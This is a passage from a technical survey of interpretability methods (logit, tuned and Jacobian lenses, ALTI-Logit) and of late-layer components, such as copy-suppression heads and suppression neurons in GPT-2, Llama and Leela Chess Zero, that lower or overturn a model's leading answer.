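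The experiments in *READ* test the readout direction only indirectly, through how well it ranks parts of a video by importance. Trędowicz and colleagues restored the highest-ranked image patches first in one run and removed them first in another, then measured the gap between the two score curves, which is larger when the ranking is better. On 2,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions, the gap was 0.396 with the plain classifier direction, 0.420 with the gradient at the end point and 0.433 with the path average, so removing credit for lengthening improved the ranking in this test. When the researchers ranked whole frames on a second dataset, Something-Something v2, the plain direction did about as well as the path average, with gaps of 0.156 and 0.154.

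### The tuned lens

All the readouts so far use w, or a direction derived from w and the stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) argued in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a fixed direction works poorly for the earlier layers. They started from models on which the logit lens failed. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21.

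Even where the readings looked sensible, they were systematically biased toward some tokens. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average probabilities over many texts with those of the model's actual output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. A lens margin on a model like GPT-Neo-2.7B may favour A in the middle layers on every input only because the lens gives A too much probability.

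Belrose and colleagues gave two reasons for these failures. Reading h(l) directly amounts to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero, but those outputs may have an average far from zero that the model relies on. Different layers may also represent the same information along different directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with the output matrix.

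The tuned lens corrects for both by fitting an affine map, a matrix P(l) and a vector q(l), for each layer. It reads P(l)h(l) + q(l) in place of h(l), then applies the usual final steps. Training starts with P(l) as the identity matrix and adjusts the map until the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. The model itself stays frozen. Leaving constants after normalisation aside, the margin becomes

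(w · P(l)h(l) + w · q(l)) / s′(l),

where s′(l) is the scale of the mapped vector. This numerator can have a different sign from w · h(l), because the map changes the direction that the readout measures and adds an offset for each layer. A tuned-lens curve can therefore cross zero at another layer, or never.

The tuned lens's training target also affects how late reversals appear. Suppose the last layers move the margin 2 nats towards B on nearly every text. The best-fitting offsets for earlier layers will include that push, so the tuned lens will already favour B before those layers. The lens is therefore most likely to show a late reversal too early, or to hide it, when the reversal follows a regular pattern.

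*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found an extreme case of this in the early layers, where the fitted matrix was effectively the identity and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens only because of its offset. Without the offset, the two lenses gave almost the same probabilities. An early tuned-lens margin may therefore mostly reflect which of the two tokens is more common in ordinary text.

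Several measurements show where along the network the fitted map changes the picture. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the lenses on 204,800 tokens in a model with 12 layers, numbered from 0. These are the percentages of tokens for which the correct next token ranked first:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
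| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens is widest at layer 6 and closes at the end. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a circuit appeared only in layers 9–11 with the logit lens, but its first visible sign came six layers earlier with the tuned lens. The choice of lens therefore matters least in the last layers and most in the middle, where the answer that leads before a late reversal usually takes its lead.

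Even under the tuned lens, a correct prediction can become wrong in a later layer. *Darkness Visible* also counts how many correct tokens first reached the top at each layer under this lens. Those counts add up to 47 percent of tokens, but only 39 percent were correct at the output. About 8 percent of tokens were therefore read correctly at some layer and incorrectly at the output. The counts don't show how late the change happened.

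The tuned lens predicts the final output better than the logit lens, but this does not make it a better guide to what a layer's vector will do. Billa tested this with steering, adding a vector to the stream to push the model towards a chosen answer. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate gave at least 99.7 percent of the best achievable effect for four of five kinds of prompt. The tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography, where steering at the layer identified by the logit lens had almost no effect. On arithmetic, steering at the layer identified by the tuned lens slightly lowered the probability of the chosen answer.

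Fitting can also hide an error. The tuned lens raised Billa's suspicious last-layer accuracy for Qwen from 0.2 to 57.6 percent, but it didn't remove the drop on Gemma. If the original readings came from a faulty last step, the fitting compensated for the fault without revealing it.

*Surrogate Fidelity* used tuned lenses to repeat an analysis of yes-or-no questions and found no sign that changing the lens made a large difference, though it describes the check as exploratory because it used a single random seed.

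### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations* introduces another fitted readout, the Jacobian lens. Researchers measure how a small change in the stream at layer l would change the final stream at the same position and every later one, then average the resulting matrices over a thousand texts. The lens multiplies h(l) by this average matrix, J(l), and then applies the model's final steps. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) is the identity, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* points out. The Jacobian lens has no offset, but it changes the readout direction, so the sign of the margin can differ here too.

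Unlike the tuned lens, it is meant to find words that the model is disposed to produce now or later, and through most of the network it predicts the next token worse than the plain logit lens does. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to count to five and introspect deeply. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the readout until the final few layers, when the next word of the count replaced them. This late, sharp switch doesn't necessarily mean that the model rejected an answer, because "thoughts" may never have been a candidate for the next word.

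In the last few layers, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses converge on the model's next-token prediction. *Silent Dissent* (2026) excludes the last layer from its comparisons because the logit and Jacobian lenses are identical there.

### Tracing a layer's update back to the input

A curve over layers doesn't show which words in the prompt contributed to a late shift. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ALTI-Logit, a method that splits each attention output into one vector per source position. It then projects each vector onto the output matrix to find how much each position added to a token's logit at that layer.

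Earlier attention layers mix information between positions, so a position in a late layer no longer represents a single input word. ALTI-Logit estimates what share of each position's vector comes from each input word, multiplies these shares through the layers, and uses the result to divide each position's logit update among the input words. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

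The method also works for the margin between two tokens, by subtracting one token's amounts from the other's. When GPT-2 Small had to choose between "has" and "have", the method traced the correct form's lead to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. Across several grammar tests, the method's rankings of input words matched the words that determine the answer better than rankings based on gradients or word deletion did.

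Dividing an attention layer's update among words does not change its total, because each position's shares add up to one. The attention part of the cumulative profile and the depth of any reversal therefore stay the same, although the curve for an individual word can change sign at a different depth. The method does not divide MLP updates, so it can't assign a late reversal by an MLP to particular words. For newer architectures, Trędowicz and colleagues point to LaTIM, a 2025 method that includes a version of ALTI-Logit for state-space language models.

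### When a reversal appears in only one readout

The last column compares each readout with the cumulative profile, for single-token answers.

| Quantity | Do the shares add up? | What is fitted | Can the sign differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative profile | Yes, to the margin | Nothing | Reference curve |
| Logit-lens margin | Changes between layers add up | Nothing | Only if the model adds constants after normalising |
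| Probability of A | Changes between layers add up | Nothing | It has no sign, and can fall while the margin rises |
| *IG-Lens* share | Yes, to the change in probability | Nothing | Yes, a share can be negative while A stays ahead |
| *READ* path average, whole layers | Yes, to the change in the lens margin | Nothing | A single share can; the total only with constants |
| Tuned lens | No | A matrix and an offset per layer | Yes |
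| Jacobian lens | No | An average matrix per layer | Yes |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes, for attention updates | Nothing trained; mixing shares estimated on each input | Not for a layer's total; yes for one word |

Suppose the cumulative profile favours A until the last layer, but the tuned lens puts B ahead several layers earlier. The residual stream may already have held enough information to predict B, in a form that a linear map can read. Or B may be the more common token, and the fitted offset favours it regardless of the prompt. Prompts on which the model chooses A help distinguish these explanations, because an offset acting alone would put B ahead there too. The last layer still matters in both cases, because the model's output depends on what the layers write along w, and the last layer wrote the part that changed the sign.

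In the opposite pattern, the tuned lens favours A until late in the network, but the profile never does. Support for A then lay outside the readout direction, and later layers did not turn it into a positive margin. The model may have computed A and then dropped it, or the lens's fitted map may use a correlation that the later layers don't. Only removing or replacing that information can show which explanation is right.

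A reversal that appears under both the logit lens and the tuned lens is less likely to be an artifact of the readout. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat a logit-lens experiment in which the examples in the prompt had wrong labels. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy again peaked at an early layer, at about 0.40–0.45, and fell to chance by the last layer. Misaligned directions therefore do not fully explain the earlier result, although average accuracy does not show how many individual margins changed sign.

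When both lenses show no early preference, their agreement is weaker evidence, because both can miss information in a nonlinear form. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to read the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the network found the right continuation on more than half of the prompts by layer 1, while the logit lens did not reach 10 percent until layer 19. The tuned lens made answers readable two to five layers earlier than the logit lens did, but most of the gap remained. Billa trained the nonlinear network on the correct answers, so part of the gap may come from the network learning the task itself.

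## Late components that suppress the leading answer

Once the readout is fixed, we can ask which heads and neurons suppress the leading answer. Researchers have studied this in most detail in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the margin rises steeply in layer 9 and then declines in layers 10 and 11.

### A margin that peaks in layer 9

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies a task called indirect object identification. A sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" introduces two names and repeats one, and the right continuation is the other name, the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the margin of the right name over the repeated one averaged 3.56 nats and was positive 99.3 percent of the time.

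The right name's average probability was only 49 percent, since words such as "the" could also follow. This may also explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. If accuracy means that the right name ranks first among all tokens, it is a stricter test than requiring a positive margin.

Wang and colleagues traced the answer through 26 attention heads. Some heads in early layers detect that a name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 move this information to the last position, where it steers later heads, called name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three main ones are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, where L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0.

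In the TransformerLens demo, the running total starts flat because the last position has little information before layer 7 about which name is repeated. The total jumps at layer 9 because that layer contains two of the three main name movers.

The decline comes mostly from heads L10H7 and L11H10, which Wang and colleagues named negative name movers. They found these heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces one head's output and holds the other heads at their original outputs. The change can then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The replacement outputs came from sentences with three unrelated names. Replacing the output of any of the three name movers lowered the margin sharply, while replacing that of L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

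Name movers and negative name movers both attend to the right name, but name movers raise its logit while negative name movers lower it. To show this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and computed what each head would write if it attended only there. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they flipped the sign of the output, the name was in the top five 98 percent of the time for the negative name movers and 12 percent for an average head.

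In the TransformerLens demo, L10H7 alone lowers the right name's margin over the wrong one by roughly 1.9 nats, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name against the right one by about seven. The name movers give the right name a larger lead than that, so the margin shrinks but stays positive.

### How copy suppression works

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a general behaviour that is often useful. It looks like a defect if we study only sentences about names, where the head reliably opposes the right answer.

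Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text. The residual stream at the last position therefore has a component along the output-matrix row for "love". An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. The query of head L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), computed from this stream, matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This makes the right word, "war", more probable, even if the head does not raise the logit of "war".

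McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to check the head's output step. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change all 50,257 logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In 78 percent of cases on real text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

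One test of the attention step used each token's output row as the query and compared it with the keys of the whole vocabulary. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and output rows, so a control used embedding-based queries to check whether the head was simply matching similar vectors. The matches were weaker, which counts against that explanation.

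To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only part of the head's output and replaced the rest with averages. From each earlier position, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token at that position, and only for the 5 percent of those tokens that the logit lens ranked as most strongly predicted. This shifted the model's output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, 76.9 percent less than replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average.

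That percentage is 82 percent when measured by the average change in loss, but 45 percent when measured by the average size of the change regardless of sign. What triggers the head is less well understood than what it outputs. When McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention only from the output-row directions of the tokens in the context, they recovered 25 percent of its effect, or 61 percent after grouping related words and fitting two adjustments per token. Something else in the residual stream helps determine where the head attends, and they don't know what it represents.

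They also don't show how strongly the head suppresses a token in each context, and a claim about reversals depends on this. A head that always removed 40 percent of A's lead would never put B in front. On the name task, the negative heads depend on the name movers' output, so they suppress less when there is less to suppress, which is one form of self-repair.

Copy suppression also affects words related to the one in the text. After "prisons", for example, L10H7 can lower "prison". If A and B are two forms of one word, the head may strongly suppress A but hardly change the margin, because it lowers B by a similar amount.

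The result is strongest for GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the same weight test picked out two of the three most negative heads on the name task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker cases in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium or Pythia.

### Lowering A or raising B

A layer that lowers A's logit by 3 and a layer that raises B's logit by 3 both contribute −3 to the margin of A over B. The cumulative profile is the same in both cases, but the model may output different words. For example, the final logits for one sentence in the TransformerLens demo are 18.09 for "Mary", 15.35 for "John" and 15.38 for "the". The table adds the effect of an imaginary late layer to these logits and holds the final normalisation fixed.

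| Added layer | Mary | John | the | Margin, Mary over John | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.09 | 15.35 | 15.38 | +2.74 | Mary |
| Lowers "Mary" by 3 | 15.09 | 15.35 | 15.38 | −0.26 | the |
| Raises "John" by 3 | 18.09 | 18.35 | 15.38 | −0.26 | John |

To tell the cases apart, we have to compute the layer's contribution to each logit separately. We also need a reference point for these contributions, since adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability. For example, lowering A's logit by 3 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising every other logit by 3.

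The usual reference is the average logit over the vocabulary. Write ū for the average row of the output matrix. With g, o(l) and s as before, and o(l) centred if the model uses LayerNorm, layer l's contribution to A's logit relative to the average is

c_A(l) = (g × (u(A) − ū)) · o(l) / s.

Replacing A with B gives c_B(l), and the layer's contribution to the margin is c_A(l) − c_B(l), because the average cancels. A layer that only suppresses A has a negative c_A(l) and a c_B(l) near zero, while a layer that only promotes B has a positive c_B(l) and a c_A(l) near zero. A layer can also lower both answers but lower A more.

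Comparing A with the average token is a convention, and a layer that raises thousands of rare tokens can make c_A(l) negative without doing anything specific to A. A head doing copy suppression should attend to an earlier occurrence of A, so its attention pattern gives further evidence. A plot of the tokens that the layer raises and lowers most also helps distinguish a layer that mostly promotes common words from one that suppresses a single name.

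### The last layer as a brake on confidence

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the last layer of GPT-2 Small lowers the probability of the right answer, partly by promoting common words. They used 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", combining 15 templates with 15 countries. When they read the residual stream layer by layer, the country's name became probable in layer 9 and the capital overtook it in layer 10. Both probabilities then fell steeply towards the output. Lv and colleagues say an earlier study missed this fall because it tracked the answer's rank rather than its probability.

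The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, explain little of the capital's fall. When Lv and colleagues blocked them, the country recovered somewhat in layer 10, but the capital gained only slightly. This fits copy suppression, because the prompt contains "France" but not "Paris". Heads known for opposing the right name can therefore support the right answer here, because lowering "France" widens the lead of "Paris" over it.

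Blocking the heads of the last layer one at a time did not remove the capital's fall either, which suggested that many heads contribute to it. Most of these heads put nearly all their attention on the first position in the text. A head always writes something, even when it attends this way, although other researchers had interpreted the pattern as a sign that a head is inactive. Lv and colleagues computed what these heads write and found that some promote common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, while others promote letters and word fragments unrelated to the question.

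For the last MLP, they used a regression. They approximated the MLP's output m by

m ≈ b + w₀a₀ + w₁a₁ + … + w₁₁a₁₁ + w_r r,

where a₀ to a₁₁ are the outputs of the layer's twelve heads and r is the stream entering the layer. The weights are single numbers and b is a vector, and all of them are the same on every prompt. A positive weight means that the MLP writes more of what that head has just written, while a negative weight means that it partly cancels the head. As a check, they replaced the MLPs with these approximations, and the capital's average logit hardly moved, from 13.15 to 13.08 or the reverse.

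In the last layer, eight of the twelve heads had positive weights, up to 1.55, while the incoming stream had a weight of 0.01. Lv and colleagues concluded that the MLP amplifies what the heads add, including their suppression of the capital. They then compared b with the average of all output rows, weighted by how often each token occurs in a copy of GPT-2's training text. A vector that points from the capital's row towards this average would lower the capital's score and favour common words.

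After projection onto the plane that contains the average row and the capital's row, b had a cosine similarity with the direction from the capital to the average of 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 Large. The second figure is weak evidence, because a random direction in the plane would score at least that high about 27 percent of the time. In GPT-2 Small, b was close to the average row, with a similarity of 0.933, but its projection matched the direction away from the capital only weakly.

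The two corrections give more direct evidence. Lv and colleagues first masked the last layer's attention so that each head could attend only to the final position. This raised the capital's probability from 13.41 to 31.68 percent after the attention sublayer, and from 5.53 to 15.51 percent in the final output. Subtracting b after the MLP as well raised the final probability to 25.93 percent.

Those figures are probabilities, so they don't show that the last layer reversed a margin. Promoting "the" and "not" may leave the margin almost unchanged if B is another capital, but if B is "not", it pushes the margin towards B and may reverse it. "Not" is a realistic choice for B, because Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small tends to continue with safe words such as "not" when the prompt has no worked examples.

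They call their account of the MLP anecdotal because they compared b with word frequencies only in GPT-2 models, lacking data on the training text of other models. The corrections did raise the right answer's probability in other models, including OPT-1.3B. In Llama-2-7B, however, only the MLP part of the pattern held. The last layer's attention helped the right answer, and only one of its 32 heads attended mostly to the first position. The last attention sublayer of a newer model therefore may not suppress the leading answer.

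### Suppression neurons and the second half of the network

Individual MLP neurons can also suppress tokens. Projecting a neuron's output weights onto the output matrix shows which tokens the neuron raises and which it lowers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) counts prediction neurons, which raise the probability of particular tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower it, in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. It uses a procedure from Gurnee et al. (2024) and text from the Pile, a large collection of training data.

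Lad and colleagues used these counts, along with experiments that deleted or swapped layers, to propose that models work in four stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the text without making much progress towards a prediction. From about the middle of the network, prediction neurons become common, and many components together turn those features into candidates for the next token. In the last stage, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues think this stage removes leftover features that would add noise to the prediction. They call the evidence for the stages tentative and the boundaries between them fuzzy.

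The deletion experiments show that most single layers are not critical. Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours preserved 72 to 95 percent of the model's original prediction accuracy, but disturbing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers badly damaged the Pythia models but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged.

Suppression can make the distribution over tokens more concentrated or more spread out. In Lad and colleagues' measurements, the distribution becomes more concentrated as suppression neurons increase, which is consistent with these neurons mostly removing weak candidates. McDougall and colleagues found that attention head L10H7 spreads the distribution out by taking probability from a leading token. A neuron that lowers token B's score contributes positively to the margin of A over B, so a late layer full of suppression neurons may widen A's lead.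 The sign of a particular margin therefore can't be inferred from the number of such neurons.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied whole layers in larger and more recent models. They used Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems, and repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it joins. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

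Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and recomputed the rest. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half did, and it had almost no effect on later tokens. But it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Through the second half, the logit lens's predictions also moved steadily closer to the model's final output. The researchers concluded that the second half makes many fairly independent adjustments to the current token's probabilities rather than building new intermediate results.

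If late layers respond little to one another, their contributions to the margin should be easier to interpret separately than those of early layers. The renewed growth at the end also means that the last few layers could more easily reverse a decision. Neither result shows that these layers do reverse decisions, since a long output may be at right angles to the readout direction and so add nothing to the margin.

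A late layer can reverse the sign of the margin even when its output points in a similar direction to the stream. Csordás and colleagues also found that, from the middle of the network onwards, layers' outputs do on average point in a similar direction to the stream, which they interpret as strengthening existing features. This similarity is measured across every direction in the stream, whereas the margin depends on only one. Suppose the stream has length 10 in some direction unrelated to the two answers and +1 along the readout direction. If a layer adds 1 to the first and −1.5 to the second, the cosine similarity between its output and the stream is about +0.47, but the projection on the readout direction goes from +1 to −0.5.

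These experiments did not test whether Llama 3.1 has copy-suppression heads. Gao and Gao's 2026 decomposition of Qwen3-4B comes closer, since that model's late MLPs opposed whichever label was correct. But it also treats the MLPs as a group, so it doesn't show whether they lowered the correct label's score or raised the wrong one's.

### Does suppression lower the training loss?

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, and A is right 80 percent of the time. If the model gives A a probability of 99 percent, its average loss is 0.93 nats. At 80 percent the loss is 0.50, the lowest it can be. These probabilities correspond to leads for A of 4.6 and 1.4 nats,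 so a late layer that reduces the lead from 4.6 to 1.4 lowers the average loss.

As long as A is right more often than B, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives A the higher probability. Hedging can therefore explain a decline like the one on the name task, but not a change of sign. A reversal lowers the expected loss only when the late component uses information that makes B more likely than A. In the proverb, for example, the familiar wording makes "war" more likely than "love", although simple copying favours "love".

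A late component that pushes against the leading answer equally on every prompt could also reverse a decision by accident, because a push that only reduces a wide lead can be larger than a narrow one. The vector b in Lv and colleagues' regression is a constant push of this kind.

There is good evidence that L10H7 helps on average. McDougall and colleagues found that replacing its output with an average raises the loss on web text, mainly through the direct path to the logits. In their appendix, they report that the head reduces overconfidence more than any other head in the model. They also write there that removing it makes the model underconfident, which would be the opposite effect and is presumably a slip. However, the head harms almost as many predictions as it helps. This isn't unusual in GPT-2 Small, where most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter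 of predictions.

The head's benefit to the finished model doesn't explain why it formed. McDougall and colleagues consider three possibilities. It may have formed to curb overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or to offset the bias towards repeating the current token that comes from using one matrix for both embeddings and output rows. The third possibility can't fully explain it, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker. To distinguish the first two, they suggest examining saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether negative heads appear together with copying heads or only once predictions become very confident.

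The evidence that suppression by the last layer as a whole is useful is weaker. Lv and colleagues argue from the loss function that suppressing the leading answer would help, and they show that removing the suppression makes correct capitals more probable. But removing any such suppression helps when the leading answer is right, and the harm would appear on text where it is wrong. Even a probability of 5.53 percent for the capital may be reasonable for a model that predicts web text, since "the capital of France is" can continue in many ways.

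Lv and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B gave the right capital an average probability of 29.11 percent, while the chat version, which was further trained on instructions and human preferences, gave it 76.60 percent. They suggest as a possible explanation that the further training weakened late-layer suppression, because people who ask for a capital want its name. The higher probability could also come from earlier layers that favour the capital more strongly.

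## Late layers that overturn a correct answer

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, the last layer of GPT-2 Small made the right capital less probable, but an answer can lose probability and still rank first. Other studies report a stronger effect, in which an intermediate layer ranks the right answer first but the model outputs a wrong one. They cover a chess network, language models that count letters or imitate misleading examples, and models that answer questions about images. Some of these studies trace the change to a single sublayer, while others don't establish that the right answer ever ranked first.

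### Forgotten puzzles in Leela Chess Zero

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose neural network is a 15-layer transformer. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its policy head turns the 64 final vectors into a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates who will win. During a game, a search program uses both outputs to explore continuations, but most of the study concerns the move that the network ranks highest without search.

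Leela's network is post-norm, so the ordinary logit lens doesn't work on it. To read a layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the output of every later sublayer to zero. They kept the later normalisations, recomputing their means and scales, but dropped their biases. They also kept Leela's multiplication of the stream by about 2.34 before each addition. The policy head then ranked the moves. This method shows which move ranks first at each depth, but it doesn't divide the final score into one amount per layer.

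In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using filters from an earlier study of the same network to select puzzles with a single best line that is hard to find without thinking ahead. To ensure that the network could follow the winning line once someone else had started it, they also required the full network to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves when the preceding correct moves were on the board.

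In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention sublayer, so the final MLP overturned it. Only a normalisation and the policy head follow that MLP, so reading the network just before the MLP is nearly the same as deleting it. This is therefore much stronger causal evidence than a lens reading from the middle of a network.

In 87.3 percent of the puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the right first moves give check or capture a piece. The network replaced them with quiet moves in 68.3 percent of cases. Yet in 97.0 percent of the puzzles, its own value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose.

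The intermediate layers might have found these moves through a crude preference for checks and captures, in which case the last layer would not have discarded any real calculation. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated three tests that earlier researchers had used to show that Leela looks ahead. In the first, they patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the *third* move of the winning line lands had an unusually large effect on the score of the first move.

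The second test removed a single attention weight in layer 12, through which one head carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. In 61.6 percent of forgotten puzzles, this changed the right move's odds more than removing all of the head's other 4,095 weights. Finally, trained probes identified the third move from the activations with up to 79 percent accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent on puzzles the network solved. Part of that difference comes from the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

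Look-ahead was therefore active in these positions, but it may not have been the reason the right move ranked first. Sandmann and colleagues checked this on puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the right move first. Removing the one attention weight took the move out of first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, other heads or simpler preferences were enough to keep it there.

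### Steering Leela away from safe play

To find out which kinds of moves the late layers make more likely, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with handwritten evaluation rules. For each layer, they averaged how much each legal move would change a measure, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. Early and middle layers tended to give more probability to attacking moves. Later layers increasingly gave more to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

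The researchers then computed the direction in the residual stream that most strengthens one of these preferences, averaged over positions from ordinary games. Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best. They subtracted its direction at layer 13, the second-to-last, using a vector half as long as the average residual stream vector, and recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

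That set contains only failures, so steering could not make the result worse. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering with the same setting solved 519 that the network had failed and lost 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. These figures and the network's original solve rate of 88.6 percent imply that about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles.

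The 34.4 percent complicates the explanation, because in those puzzles no layer's first choice was the full solution. Steering makes the network bolder, and bold moves often solve puzzles. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles fits the idea that a preference for safe play had displaced the right moves, but their right moves may just have ranked closer to first. Sandmann and colleagues call safety preferences a primary cause but acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements them.

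The layer that overturns the correct answers to these puzzles also makes the network a far better player. In a tournament between the move rankings from different layers, layer 13 reached an Elo rating of 1670 and the full network reached 2268. By the usual Elo formula, the full network would score about 97 percent of the points against layer 13. Some of the gap may come from the lens, since Leela was never trained to choose moves from layer 13. Even so, replacing the full network with the layer 13 reading would clearly be a bad way to recover the lost answers.

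The training objective would have favored the winning move in the forgotten puzzles, not the safe one. Leela's policy head learns to match how often a search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits. By the network's own training loss, the second-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5 percent of the puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training, so the network may have applied a preference for safe moves that serves it well in ordinary games.

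### Counting letters

Counting how often a letter occurs in a word is a much simpler task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers balanced between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts.

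The models nevertheless represented the count. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter, and at the last token of the word, the probes predicted the count with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers. The test words were absent from the training data, so the probes could not rely on memorised words. At the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent. Some of the information was therefore lost on the way to the final token, before any late layer could oppose it there.

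To find where the models shifted away from the correct answer, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after late sublayers. Each time, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's final answer. The table shows how many percentage points each sublayer added to this difference, averaged over about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly.

| Model | Second-to-last MLP | Last attention | Last MLP |
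|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | negligible | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 9 | 8 |

The 7.5-point figure is for Llama-3.2-3B alone. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention sublayer contributed slightly more than the last MLP, so "the last MLP suppresses the count" describes only Llama well. Datta and colleagues found similar profiles in larger and instruction-tuned versions.

A gap between two probabilities can widen without any change in the margin, for example when a layer doubles both by removing probability from words that aren't numbers. Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues also report that the last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percent. If that means percentage points on the same prompts, and the gap grew by only 17 points, then the probability of the correct count also rose, by about 13 points, in the layer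 that supposedly suppressed it.

The choice of prompts also affects the curve. The rival is whatever the model answered, so the gap always ends up positive on these prompts. In early layers, neither number has much probability, so the gap is close to zero. The average gap must therefore rise somewhere, even if the model guesses at random and no component ever pushes against a right answer that is ahead.

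Activation patching gives some evidence of suppression. Datta and colleagues copied activations from a prompt on which the model favoured the correct count into a prompt with a different word or letter. Copying the activations of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model further from that count, by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two prompts. The head therefore pushed the output away from the correct count even on prompts where the model favoured that count, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 push the output away from the right name. Such a head may contribute to wrong answers, but its presence doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

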